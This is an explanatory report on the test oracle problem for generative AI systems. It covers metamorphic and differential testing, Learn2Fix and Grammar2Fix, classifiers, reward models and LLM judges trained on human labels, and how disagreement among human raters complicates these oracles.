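# Learning a Test Oracle for Generative AI from Human Labels When Human Raters Disagree

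## What is a test oracle, and why do generative systems lack one?

In software testing, a test oracle is anything that determines whether a system's output is acceptable. It can be a line of code, a second program, a written specification or a person. Most testing methods assume that someone could, in principle, state the right output. This assumption is harder to meet for generative AI systems, which produce text, images, music or code on request, because one request can have many good answers. One workaround is to train a model, called a learned oracle, on outputs that people have judged acceptable or unacceptable, so that it can predict such judgements. But people often disagree about the outputs, so the training data includes their disagreement.

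An ordinary test has four parts: an input, the program (the system under test), the output and the verdict. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) uses the function isLeapYear as an example. A tester gives it the year 1900 and it returns "false". A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, unless it is divisible by 100 but not by 400. So 1900 was not a leap year, and the verdict is a pass. The oracle here is the calendar rule, which is easy to apply.

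When the system under test is a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text to generate more text, the input might be a request for a short reply to a customer whose parcel came two weeks late. The model returns four polite sentences with an apology and the offer of a refund. No rule produces the correct reply to compare this one against. The company may not want to offer refunds, and customers may disagree about whether the apology is gracious or grovelling. The difficulty of obtaining a reliable and affordable oracle is called the oracle problem. According to *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026), the only way to know whether an output is right for many systems is to redo the work, by hand or by expensive judgement.

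### Four kinds of oracle

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) classifies 694 publications on test oracles from 1978, when the term first appeared, to 2012. Of these, 317 dealt with specified oracles, 245 with derived oracles, 76 with implicit oracles, and 56 with cases where no automatic oracle exists and a person has to judge.

A specified oracle compares a system's behaviour with an explicit description of what the system should do. The description may be a formal model or an assertion, a true-or-false condition that a programmer places in the code. Some requirements on generated text can be checked this way. In *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software*, Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues (2025) contrast requiring a response to follow a fixed data format with requiring it to be polite. Because a language model can answer the same request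 differently each time, they propose running each test repeatedly. The format rule should hold in every run, while politeness might only need to hold in most. Repeated runs account for the variation, but the test still needs a way to decide whether each reply is polite.

Where no specification exists, testers can derive an oracle from other material, such as documentation, records of past runs or an earlier version of the program. Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta (2025), in *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing*, describe the common practice of treating the previous version's behaviour as correct. Tests built this way catch later regressions but miss faults already present in that version. They also work poorly for generated text, because a new version of a language model will word the customer reply differently, and the new wording may be just as good.

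Implicit oracles rely on general knowledge that holds for nearly all programs, such as that a crash is an error, so they need no information about what a program is for. Meta has used one widely since 2017, according to Harman and colleagues. Generated content can be badly wrong without triggering an implicit oracle. *Software Testing of Generative AI Systems* (Aleti, 2023) cites a medical chatbot built on the language model GPT-3 that ran normally and wrote a grammatical sentence, but told a user who asked whether to end their life that it believed they should.

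The remaining option is the human oracle, which Barr and colleagues treat as the final source of oracle information because people may know expectations and norms that nobody wrote down. The research they survey mostly tries to reduce the tester's work by using fewer tests, shorter tests and inputs that are easier to read. They also mention an early trial in which online crowd workers judged the outputs. This was feasible, but the workers needed enough documentation to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. In this report, a rater is a person who labels outputs, and a label is one rater's recorded verdict on one output, such as pass or fail, or a score.

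### Checks that need no right answer

Two kinds of derived oracle deserve a closer look, because both give verdicts without anyone knowing the correct output.

Metamorphic testing compares two runs of the same system. The tester states a relation that must hold between the outputs whenever some relation holds between the inputs. With *f* for the system and *x*₁ and *x*₂ for the inputs, it has the form

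*R*in(*x*₁, *x*₂) ⇒ *R*out(*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂)).

Barr and colleagues give the relation *e*ᵃ · *e*⁻ᵃ = 1 for testing a program that computes the exponential function. The tester runs the program on 0.3 and −0.3 and multiplies the results. If the product differs from 1 by more than rounding error, the program has a fault. The tester can detect this without knowing the correct value of *e* to the power 0.3.

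Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, applied the method to three language models. In one test, GPT-4 had to classify a statement as following from a description, contradicting it, or neither. It answered "neither" for one input and "follows" for a paraphrase. A paraphrase should not change the answer, so at least one answer was wrong. Cho and colleagues ran about 560,000 tests using 36 such relations, and the models violated the relation in 18% of them. They checked more than 900 violations by hand and found that 62% were real faults.

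In about 27% of the tests, the relation held even though the model's first output was wrong, because a model can make the same mistake twice. The percentages would differ for newer models, but a consistency check will still miss errors that a model repeats. False alarms came partly from the transformations, which sometimes changed an input's meaning, and partly from questions with several good answers. When asked how Charles I and Charles II were related, a model could say "son" or "successor", and the comparison counted the difference as a failure. *LLMORPH* (2026), which presents the tool used in these experiments, reports false-alarm rates from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task.

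With free text, the tester also needs a way to decide whether two differently worded outputs mean the same thing, which is itself a small oracle problem. Cho and colleagues used an automatic similarity score, which sometimes failed to match "unknown" with another wording of the same answer. In the late parcel example, a tester could paraphrase the request and require both replies to mention the delay, but no relation between the two replies would show whether either is tactful.

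Differential testing gives the same input to two systems that should agree and treats a disagreement as a possible fault. If one version of isLeapYear omits the exception for centuries, it returns "true" for 1900 while the correct version returns "false", and the tester knows to investigate. Aleti notes that two tools for testing neural networks, DeepXplore and DLFuzz, search for inputs on which similar models disagree. But two language models asked for the customer reply will produce different text nearly every time, and the difference is not evidence of a fault in either.

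Agreement is also weaker evidence of correctness than it looks. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) describes an audit that keeps a test only if every available program from an accepted set gives the same answer. The paper reports this only as agreement among those programs, not as correctness, because accepted programs may share a defect.

Another way to avoid the problem is to create outputs whose verdict is known in advance. A tester can take a correct answer and swap a name, change a number or insert a negation. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* points out that each altered answer then comes with its own oracle. The verdict is no longer guaranteed when a language model writes the wrong answers. The method also covers only the outputs created this way, while the tester wants verdicts on what the system under test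 produced.

### The problem as it stands for generative AI

Aleti explains that generative AI has an oracle problem because creative outputs often have no single correct version to compare against. Their quality depends on individual preference, cultural context and creative intent, which automatic measures of fluency or coherence may not capture. Testing therefore needs human judgement, but a generative system requires so many test cases that labelling them one by one can be infeasible, and the labellers may not reach a consensus.

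Reusing a fixed set of questions and answers still requires fresh judgement. Somebody has to write the set, and Aleti warns that models trained on internet text may already have the questions and answers in their training data, which would inflate their scores.

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) identifies the same difficulty in agents, which are systems that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks with software tools. The same query may produce different and equally acceptable responses. What counts as acceptable can also depend on who is asking, since a product manager and a technical lead may need different answers. An oracle has to allow this variation and still catch real failures.

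These difficulties need different remedies. When a request has many good answers, a single rater can still read each reply and judge it, but there are too many cases for one person to judge. Aleti therefore proposes an oracle that learns from a limited number of questions to people. Conflicting labels are harder to deal with, because more labelling provides more verdicts but may also reveal more conflicts.

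### Where a verdict gets its authority

Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies in which a language model writes a test oracle or acts as one. They distinguish an oracle's source of authority, which is what one would cite to defend a verdict, from its mechanism, which is how it computes a pass or fail. Others tend to conflate these. For example, two assertions about leap years can look identical even though one encodes the written calendar rule and the other encodes a model's guess.

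In their count, 35 studies rely on a written description of intended behaviour, 17 on the existing code or its tests, and 17 on the model's own knowledge. Seven rely on criteria that a person supplied, five on a separate implementation, and two on an earlier version.

An LLM judge, a language model prompted or trained to give verdicts on outputs, is a mechanism, and human labels are one source its verdicts can rest on. LLM judges appear in 22 of the 83 studies. Their verdicts rested on the model's own knowledge in nine of these, a specification in eight and a person's criteria in three. If a company asks a language model whether the parcel reply is polite, the verdict rests on whatever the model picked up in training. If the company first trains that model to reproduce its raters' labels, the verdict rests on the raters, although the two set-ups may look the same from outside.

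The review excludes studies that test language models themselves, so its counts describe oracles for other software. Extending the distinction to generative systems relies on argument, and Mughal and Bilal present their ranking of sources as a conceptual claim, not a measured result. The distinction still identifies what to examine in a learned oracle. When raters disagree, the disagreement lies within the oracle's source of authority, so a better model would not settle it.

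### Counting an oracle's mistakes

Suppose a rater labels 200 customer replies and an oracle then gives its own verdicts on the same replies. The numbers here are invented.

| | Oracle: pass | Oracle: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater: acceptable | 145 | 15 | 160 |
| Rater: unacceptable | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 155 | 45 | 200 |

The 10 unacceptable replies that the oracle passed are false passes. The 15 acceptable replies that it failed are false fails. Precision is the share of the oracle's fail verdicts that are right, here 30 out of 45, or 67%. Recall is the share of unacceptable replies that the oracle catches, here 30 out of 40, or 75%. Both can also be computed for pass verdicts, so readers need to know which verdicts a study's figures describe. Overall accuracy can be misleading because an oracle that passed every reply would agree with the rater 80% of the time without catching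 any unacceptable replies.

Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if it makes no false passes and complete if it makes no false fails. Both definitions refer to a "ground truth", an imagined oracle that always gives the right answer. They concede that nobody can know this ground truth except in the most trivial cases. They add that if we regard human oracles as correct, correctness becomes "a subjective human assessment". The calendar rule can serve as the ground truth for isLeapYear, but for the parcel replies we have to use the rater's labels, and another rater might have labelled them differently.

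This already happens in practice. Harman and colleagues report from their testing of social platforms at Meta that the right oracle for one user may contradict the right oracle for another. For their review, Mughal and Bilal had a language model sort papers by relevance, then independently screened the same 385 papers. They disagreed on 71 and settled most of those by rule, for example keeping any paper that one marked "include" and the other "maybe". Measured against the resulting consensus, the model had missed one relevant paper out of 115. A different rule could have given the model a different score.

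Aleti hopes that examining disputed cases will help a team converge on one policy. Until then, each rater's labels produce their own version of the table above. Suppose a second rater accepts 12 of the 40 replies that the first rejected, and otherwise agrees with the first. If the oracle had failed nine of those 12, its precision drops from 67% to 47%, even though its verdicts are the same.

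## How can software learn a person's pass or fail verdicts from a few questions?

With a single rater, a learned oracle only has to predict that person's verdicts, and nobody has to decide whose labels count. Software testing researchers first worked on this simpler case with ordinary programs. *Using Machine Learning to Generate Test Oracles* (Fontes and Gay, 2021) reviews 22 studies of oracles built with machine learning. In 55% of them, the model predicts the correct output, which the test then compares with the program's actual output. In another 27%, the model learns metamorphic relations. In only 18% does it learn the verdict itself, although this approach suits generative systems best because it does not require a single correct reply to the customer with the late parcel. Fontes and Gay list training data among the main obstacles, because assembling it may take people a lot of work.

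Active learning can reduce that work by letting the learner choose which examples a person should label next, instead of training on a fixed set of labelled examples. A common strategy, which *Causal-Guided Active Learning for Debiasing Large Language Models* (2024) describes, is to ask about the examples where the model is least certain, since a label for a case the model already gets right adds little.

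*Human-In-The-Loop Automatic Program Repair* (Böhme, Geethal and Pham, 2019) describes Learn2Fix, a tool that uses active learning to deal with bugs that only a person can recognise, because the program runs normally but returns the wrong answer. A user reports one input that goes wrong. Learn2Fix then shows the user other inputs with the program's outputs and asks whether the bug appears there too, which the user can answer without understanding the code. Learn2Fix learns a test oracle from the answers, and the oracle helps choose which tests the user labels next. The labelled tests go to an automatic repair tool, which changes the program until it passes all of them.

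### One bug in a triangle program

The example in the paper is a short program that takes three side lengths and classifies the triangle as equilateral, isosceles, scalene or invalid. To check that all sides are equal, its programmer wrote a==b==c. The programming language C evaluates this from left to right. For the input (2,2,2), it first compares 2 with 2, which gives 1, the number C uses for "true". It then compares this 1 with the third side, 2, and the check fails. The program therefore returns "isosceles" for an equilateral triangle. The same mistake makes it return "equilateral" for (3,3,1), because the third side is 1.

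Learn2Fix starts from (2,2,2) and its wrong output, and repeats these steps:

1. It picks a test that the user has labelled as failing and changes some of the numbers, for example by adding or subtracting one.
2. It runs the program on the new input and records the output.
3. It decides whether to ask the user about this test. If not, it discards the test and returns to step 1.
4. The user labels the test as passing or failing.
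5. It retrains the oracle on all the labels collected so far.

The process ends when the user has answered a set number of questions or when ten minutes have passed.

Small changes to a failing input often produce another failing input. Böhme and colleagues generated ten tests from (2,2,2) by changing each side by at most one. Three of them also fail. The program classifies (2,2,1) and (3,3,1) as equilateral, and (3,3,3) as isosceles. If the tool had drawn three random integers from the full range a computer can store, it would almost never have hit the bug.

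The oracle in this version is a logical condition on the inputs and the output, and a test fails if it satisfies the condition. For this bug, the complete condition is

*a* = *b* ∧ *a* ≠ 1 ∧ [(*c* = *a* ∧ *o* = 2) ∨ (*c* = 1 ∧ *o* = 1)].

Here *a*, *b* and *c* are the sides, ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", and *o* is the program's output, with 1 for equilateral and 2 for isosceles. Inside the square brackets, the part before ∨ covers equilateral triangles that the program labels isosceles, and the part after it covers isosceles triangles that the program labels equilateral.

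Learn2Fix approximates this condition from the user's answers. It starts with one label, a failure, and the simplest condition that fits is one that every test satisfies. The first oracle therefore fails every test, and passing labels then narrow the condition. The oracle learns only which triangles this program misclassifies. Böhme and colleagues believe this is much more efficient than learning how the program should behave.

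### Choosing the questions

Most tests pass, even close to a known failure. A tool that asked about tests at random would collect many passing labels and few failing ones, so the oracle would have little evidence about the bug. This class imbalance also makes accuracy misleading, as with the oracle that passed every customer reply. In preliminary experiments, Böhme and colleagues tried popular classifiers such as the support vector machine, which separates examples into two groups. Its accuracy was well above 90%, but it passed every test, and even nearly all the failing examples in its own training data.

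Learn2Fix therefore asks the user about a test whenever the current oracle predicts that it will fail, rather than choosing the tests the oracle is least certain about. The user's answer either gives the oracle another example of the bug or corrects its prediction.

When the oracle predicts a pass, Learn2Fix estimates the probability of a fail to decide whether to ask the user. The oracle gives only a verdict, so the tool estimates this probability from a committee of hypothetical classifiers. Suppose the oracle passes (3,3,1). Learn2Fix changes this input slightly, say to (4,4,1), and trains two temporary oracles. Both are trained on all the real labels plus an invented label for (4,4,1), which is "pass" for one oracle and "fail" for the other. Each then gives a verdict on (3,3,1). The tool does this with ten such neighbours and asks the user if at least half of the 20 verdicts are "fail".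 Each neighbour is labelled once as a pass and once as a fail, so the invented labels favour neither verdict.

### How accurate were the oracles?

Böhme and colleagues tested Learn2Fix on 552 C programs from online programming contests. Each program had one bug and came with a corrected version. Instead of asking a user for a verdict, the researchers counted a test as failing if the two versions returned different outputs. They then compared the oracle's verdicts with tests people had written for the same programs, on average 42 passing and 13 failing tests per program.

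For the median program, the oracle predicted 75% of these tests correctly with a limit of 10 questions and 84% with a limit of 30. It caught 76% to 80% of the failing tests, and raising the limit did not significantly change that share. The extra questions mostly reduced how often the oracle failed tests that should pass.

Geethal, Böhme and Pham published an extended journal version in 2023, also called *Human-In-The-Loop Automatic Program Repair*. They tried other kinds of classifier in place of the logical condition and allowed at most 20 questions per program. The table gives results for the median program.

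| Classifier | Accuracy | Share of failing tests caught | Share of fail verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical condition | 82% | 77% | 59% |
| Decision tree | 89% | 80% | 76% |
| AdaBoost (many decision trees combined) | 89% | 77% | 79% |
| Naive Bayes | 83% | 66% | 68% |
| Support vector machine | 82% | 31% | 58% |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 72% | 48% | 33% |

The support vector machine was about as accurate as the logical condition but caught fewer than a third of the failures, a difference that accuracy alone would not have shown. The classifiers in the first three rows must reproduce every training label, while the others can ignore a few labels to find a simpler pattern. Reproducing every label worked better here, which makes sense when all the labels are right.

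The steering also found failures more often than random questions would have. For the median program, with the decision tree, about 23% of the generated tests failed, compared with 62% of the tests that Learn2Fix asked about. This comparison does not measure how much accuracy the steering adds to the finished oracle.

Geethal and colleagues also ran a pilot with six people, using the triangle program. The participants knew what the program was meant to do but did not see its code. Each had ten minutes to answer at most 20 questions, and had to supply the right output whenever they labelled a test as failing. They took between 2 and 40 seconds to answer each question. Five people made no mistakes, and one labelled two passing tests as failing. The resulting oracles were 91% accurate on average and caught every failing test in a separate set, although a quarter of their fail verdicts were wrong.

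Fewer than 1% of the tests generated in the pilot failed, but on average 58% of the tests shown to participants did. Because the tool was so selective, participants sometimes had to wait a long time for the next question. They said the questions were easy, and some answered faster towards the end because they had noticed the pattern in the failures. The pilot shows that people can use the tool, but anyone who knows basic geometry will give the same answers about triangles.

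### From numbers to text

Learn2Fix works only on programs that take a fixed number of numeric inputs and return a number. *Human-in-the-Loop Oracle Learning for Semantic Bugs in String Processing Programs* (Kapugama, Pham and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to programs that take text. Its tool, Grammar2Fix, also starts from one failing input and asks a person about others.

In the Grammar2Fix paper's example, a program counts vowels but its list of vowels is missing the lower-case "a". A user reports that it gives the wrong count for "coverage". Many explanations would fit this one failure, such as the word's length or its first letter. Grammar2Fix first looks for the smallest piece of the input that still fails. It cuts the word up and asks the user about the pieces. The program handles "cove" and "r" correctly but fails on "rage", "ra" and finally "a".

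Grammar2Fix uses these answers to build a regular grammar, a simple kind of pattern that a text either matches or does not. The first pattern requires an "a" but allows only letters from "coverage" around it. Grammar2Fix then loosens the pattern to allow any other characters. If necessary, it adds random text before or after a failing input to check that the result still fails.

It also replaces the characters in the smallest failing input to test whether those particular characters matter. If that input were "abab", the tool would try versions such as "cdcd", which keep the pattern but change the letters. In the vowel program, no other character triggers the bug, so the tool keeps the "a".

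In the last step, Grammar2Fix generates more inputs and asks the person about those its grammar predicts will pass. If the person reports a failure that the grammar missed, Grammar2Fix learns another grammar from it and adds this as an alternative. Learn2Fix mostly asks about predicted failures instead.

Kapugama and colleagues tested the tool on 329 programs, again using corrected versions in place of people. The median number of questions was 42, which they estimate would take a person under three minutes at four seconds per answer. After about 12 questions, the median oracle caught 30% of the failing inputs. Another 20 questions, mostly about replaced characters, raised this to 88%, and the final ten raised it to 97%.

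The paper's summary gives precision and recall above 96%, but the detailed results are slightly more mixed. For the median program, 100% of the fail verdicts and 94% of the pass verdicts were right, and overall accuracy was 92%. More than half of the programs were student solutions to two assignments, and median accuracy on these was 99%. It was 78% on the 152 programs from the contest collection that Learn2Fix also used. Results on small programs with similar bugs may therefore be a poor guide to results on more varied ones. Fontes and Gay similarly found that the field as a whole relied too heavily on toy examples.

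### A proposal for generated text

In 2023, Aleti, who also worked on Grammar2Fix, proposed a similar approach for generative AI called Learn2Discover. The tool would learn to recognise biased output, such as stereotypes or cultural assumptions in medical text. A person would label test cases from the system under test as "biased" or "unbiased", and the tool would train an oracle on the labels. The person would then label the cases where the oracle was uncertain, and the tool would retrain it. The paper outlines the method but reports no experiment.

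Aleti rejects grammars for this purpose because learning them would take too much computation. The alternative is to fine-tune a language model, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of labelled examples. Such a model already handles differences in wording, so it would not need to learn from scratch that two sentences express the same stereotype.

It is unclear how many labels this would take. Aleti wants the oracle to be as accurate as possible with a limited number of questions, but also writes that the oracle needs a vast array of labelled examples covering different patients, medical contexts and ways of writing. The 20 questions that were enough for many of Learn2Fix's programs are a poor guide, because each of those oracles had to describe only one bug. Aleti also expects the training to continue indefinitely, because biased language changes over time.

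Learn2Fix and Learn2Discover also choose their questions differently. Learn2Fix moved away from asking about uncertain cases because failures were rare. If biased outputs are also rare, Learn2Discover may need a similar change, or many of its questions could be about harmless text.

Learn2Discover is also meant for several raters, such as programmers, users and clients. When their labels for an item conflict, Aleti would return it to the team for discussion. An oracle can be uncertain about an output because it was trained on too few similar examples, and more labels will help with that. But it can also be uncertain because people judge such outputs differently. Aleti describes contested items as boundary cases, and a tool that selects uncertain outputs is likely to pick those. The outputs it asks about might therefore produce more disagreement than a random sample would.

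Aleti also hopes the questions will make people reflect on their unconscious biases. If they do, raters may change their standards partway through, and their early labels may no longer match their later views. By contrast, the right answer for (2,2,2) in the triangle program doesn't change between the first question and the twentieth.

### What changes with generated text

The high accuracy of Learn2Fix and Grammar2Fix depends on conditions that generated text mostly does not meet. Most importantly, every test has a definite correct output, so a corrected program could answer questions in place of the user in the experiments. Geethal and colleagues ran each of their 552 programs 30 times with up to 20 questions per run, which could require some 300,000 answers for each type of classifier. There is no corrected program for judging whether an apology is gracious or grovelling, so people would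 have to give all the answers in a comparable experiment on customer replies.

The tests also have to be simple enough to describe with a few values. A test of the triangle program consists of three side lengths and one output, and adding one to a side gives a clear nearby case. Of the 3,902 programs in the contest collection, only 552 met the requirements for Learn2Fix. Most of the others had inputs longer than one line, or inputs or outputs that were not numbers. A customer reply has no obvious equivalent of adding one to a side length. Inserting "not" can reverse the verdict, while rewriting every sentence may leave it unchanged. A language model can represent such differences better than a decision tree, but it would still have to learn which ones matter to the rater.

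Another difficulty is that a generative system routinely gives different replies to the same request. Kapugama and colleagues left out student programs that behaved differently from one run to the next. A request that fails once may produce an acceptable reply the next time, so a tool that explores similar requests may lose track of the failure. The oracle would have to judge individual replies, because the request alone would not determine the verdict.

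Both tools also work on one known bug at a time, starting from an example of it. An oracle for a company's customer replies needs to catch many kinds of failure, including some nobody has reported yet. A reply can be rude, offer a refund the company does not want to give, or misstate when the parcel will arrive, and an oracle that learns to spot one of these may miss the others.

The tools treat the person's labels as correct. Geethal and colleagues therefore picked participants who understood triangles, and they found in a separate experiment that wrong labels made the oracles worse. Kapugama and colleagues suggest that several users who report the same bug could share the questions. Sharing works for counting vowels, where any careful user would give the same answers, but two customers may label the same apology differently. The learner behind Learn2Fix's logical conditions searches for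 a condition that covers all the failing tests and none of the passing ones. If one user labels a test as passing and another labels it as failing, no such condition exists.

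## How is an oracle for generated content trained from human labels?

A language model can already handle differences in wording, but it does not come with a company's standard for an acceptable reply, so an oracle for a support chatbot has to learn that standard from human labels.

Suppose the company's raters have labelled 1,000 of the chatbot's replies as pass or fail. The company can fine-tune a classifier on these labels. It can instead have the raters compare pairs of replies and train a reward model, which gives each reply a numerical score. Or it can use an LLM judge and revise its prompt until the verdicts match the labels. These methods are simplest when each reply has one label. If several raters labelled the same reply, the company can pool their labels into one, for example by majority, or train the oracle on the full distribution of labels.

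### Training, tuning and held-out labels

Whichever method it picks, the company should divide the labelled replies into three sets. The oracle learns from the training labels. The company uses the tuning labels, which researchers usually call a validation set, to choose between versions of the oracle. It should use the held-out labels only to measure the finished oracle. With 1,000 replies, a reasonable split might be 600, 200 and 200. Replies from the same conversation should stay in the same set, because they resemble each other and splitting them up would make the test too easy.

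If the company tries several versions and reports the one that does best on the held-out labels, the result will look slightly too good, because some versions do well on those replies by luck. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) trained judges on 9,615 real replies from online shopping chatbots and tested them on 1,941. Three raters had scored each reply from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation. The researchers trained each judge from two starting points and reported the version that did better on the test replies, so their best figures may be a little high.

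### A classifier trained on pass and fail labels

The classifier reads the customer's message and the chatbot's reply, and outputs a probability *p* that a rater would fail the reply. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which for one reply is

−[*y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)].

Here *y* is 1 if the rater failed the reply and 0 if the rater passed it. When the rater failed the reply, the loss is 0.11 if the classifier gave a fail a probability of 0.9, 0.51 if it gave 0.6, and 2.30 if it gave 0.1, so the loss is largest for confident mistakes. Training minimises the average loss over all the training replies.

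The company needs a threshold to turn the probability into a verdict. A threshold of 0.5 is suitable only if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Suppose a false pass, such as an insulting reply that reaches a customer, does nine times as much harm as a false fail, which only sends a good reply to an employee for a second look. If a false fail does one unit of harm, the average harm is 9*p* from passing a reply and 1 − *p* from failing it. Failing does less harm on average whenever *p* is above 0.1, so the threshold should be 0.1.

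This calculation assumes that the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that raters would fail about 10% of the replies assigned a probability of 0.1. If the probabilities are not calibrated, the company can try several thresholds on the tuning labels and keep the one with the lowest total cost.

### An early oracle learned from crowd labels

In *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing*, Dorner, Peychev and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier of this kind on the judgements of online crowd workers, to learn when a filter for toxic comments should treat two similar comments alike. Replacing a mention of one group of people with another usually should not change the filter's result, but calling a film "gay" instead of "old" should, because it turns an ordinary complaint into a slur.

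The researchers generated 100,000 pairs of comments, too many to label, so they used active learning. In each of six rounds, they chose the 1,000 pairs the classifier was least certain about and asked one rater about each. After they discarded failed queries, 5,490 labels remained.

The classifier predicted "treat alike" too often. To find labels that might have caused this, Dorner and colleagues took the pairs that both the rater and the classifier had labeled "treat alike", picked the 500 the classifier was least certain about, and asked two more raters about each. For 47% of these pairs, the majority of the three raters wanted different treatment. The researchers updated the labels, which changed about 4% of the training data, and retrained the classifier.

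They then tested the classifier on 500 random pairs, each labeled by a majority vote of five raters. For 21% of the pairs, most raters wanted different treatment. The table shows how many of these pairs the classifier caught and how many of the others it flagged by mistake.

| Threshold | Caught before relabelling | Caught after relabelling | Flagged by mistake after relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
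| 0.5 | 15.1% | 28.6% | 4.5% |
| 0.1 | 23.7% | 35.0% | 7.0% |
| 0.01 | 45.7% | 46.6% | 13.2% |

At a threshold of 0.5, relabelling nearly doubled the share of pairs caught. Lowering the threshold helped even more but caused more false alarms. Even at 0.01, the classifier missed more than half of the pairs it should have flagged. It had given those pairs a probability of 1% or less, so its probabilities were not calibrated. Overall accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 was 81%, compared with 79% for always answering "alike".

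The researchers did not recheck any pair that a rater had called different, so the relabelling could only correct labels in one direction. It is unclear how many of the changed labels were mistakes. Dorner and colleagues report substantial disagreement among their raters, and they had deliberately chosen uncertain pairs. With one rater per pair, some labels may have depended on who answered.

### A reward model trained on comparisons

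For a reward model, raters see two replies to the same message and choose the better one. This is often easier than giving a score and often produces more reliable answers, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning. The company can also use active learning to choose which pairs to show them. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) describes a method that trains several reward models and asks people about the pairs on which the models disagree most.

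The reward model gives each reply a score *r*. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for comparisons, turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B:

*P*(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*A − *r*B))),

where exp(*x*) means *e* to the power *x*. Suppose reply A scores 2.0 and reply B scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and the formula gives a probability of 82% that the rater chooses A. During training, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice. It is 0.20 if the rater chose A and 1.70 if the rater chose B. This is the cross-entropy loss again, applied to score differences.

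Only the difference between two replies' scores affects the prediction, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would predict the same choices as 2.0 and 0.5. The model can even add a different constant to the scores for each customer message without changing the loss. *Poolwise* (2026) explains that these constants make no difference when the company picks the best of several replies to one message, but they do when it applies one pass mark to all messages.

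Suppose two replies about the late parcel score 2.0 and 0.5, and two replies about a broken kettle score −1.0 and −2.5. With a pass mark of 0, both parcel replies pass and both kettle replies fail. But the raters never compared a parcel reply with a kettle reply, and they could have made the same choices if both parcel replies were unacceptable and both kettle replies were fine. A rater who has to choose between two rude replies will pick the less rude one, and the training data will record that reply as the winner.

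So the company needs more information about where the line between pass and fail is. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that uses such as safety checks may require an extra calibration step to convert scores into probabilities. The company could fit this step on a few hundred pass and fail labels, but using the same conversion for every message would not remove the differences between messages.

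Another option is to compare every reply with fixed reference replies. *RRC* (2026) scores a reply by how many of a small set of "anchor" replies it beats. RRC uses these scores to train language models, and its anchors come from a model. For an oracle, raters could instead choose as the anchor a reply they consider barely acceptable, and any reply that beats it would pass. Each kind of customer message would probably need its own anchor.

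The company could also use an existing reward model. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) presents models trained on 26 million curated preference examples, far more than most companies could collect. But such a model reflects what other people preferred in other situations. *GrowLoop* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested one of the Skywork models on conversations where most users wanted companionship or emotional support. The model's rankings had a correlation of −0.20 with those of human experts, so it tended to rank replies higher when the experts ranked them lower. The experts favoured brief replies, while the model ranked long, detailed ones higher.

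### An LLM judge adjusted to labelled cases

With an LLM judge, the company usually leaves the language model unchanged and writes a prompt for it. The prompt contains a rubric, which is a list of criteria for judging an output, and perhaps some labelled examples. The company then revises the prompt until the judge's verdicts match the labels.

The wording of the rubric can greatly affect how well a model agrees with human raters. Janusko and colleagues replaced a short rubric with the full guidelines given to the human raters. For toxicity, this raised one model's agreement with the raters from −0.40 to 0.76, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. For bias and personalisation, the longer text raised agreement for some models and lowered it for others.

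The researchers also tried a method that falls between prompting and fine-tuning. They trained 32 lists of numbers, which the model processes at the start of the prompt as if they were words. Training used the cross-entropy loss and did not change the model's own parameters. The method beat the short rubric for all four models and all three qualities, but people cannot check the trained numbers by reading them, as they can with a rubric.

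#### EvalGen and changing criteria

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, present EvalGen, a tool that helps developers build such checks from a small number of grades. For the support chatbot, it would work as follows:

1. The language model GPT-4 reads the chatbot's instructions and suggests criteria, such as "mentions the delay" or "has fewer than 100 words". The developer edits the list.
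2. GPT-4 writes several candidate checks for each criterion. Some are short programs, which suit word counts. Others are prompts for an LLM judge, which suit tone.
3. While the candidates run, the developer grades some of the replies as good or bad.
4. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the candidate that best matches the grades, and shows the developer how close the match is.

A good match means the checks fail many of the bad replies and few of the good ones. The developer gives only one grade per reply, so EvalGen assumes a good reply meets every criterion. A bad grade does not show which criterion the reply failed.

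Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen with SPADE, an automatic tool that chooses its own criteria. They used 84 outputs from a system that extracts information from medical conversations, and 100 product descriptions. Two of the researchers graded all the outputs, but EvalGen received only 16 grades for each task. On the product descriptions, EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the bad outputs, compared with 49% for SPADE's nine checks. Both tools wrongly failed 39% of the good outputs. On the medical task, both caught only 33% of the bad outputs and wrongly failed 10% of the good ones. Sixteen grades were enough to choose among candidate checks, but the resulting oracles were still weak.

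The researchers also watched nine practitioners use EvalGen to check a system that listed well-known people and things mentioned in tweets. Many participants changed their criteria as they graded. Two initially failed any output that included an item that wasn't a proper noun, but later accepted outputs if most of the items were proper nouns. Others added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. People work out some of the criteria they need for grading only as they grade.

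One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they did not consider bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. The participants rated on a scale from 1 to 7 whether the finished checks matched their grades, and their answers ranged from 1 to 6, with a median of 4.

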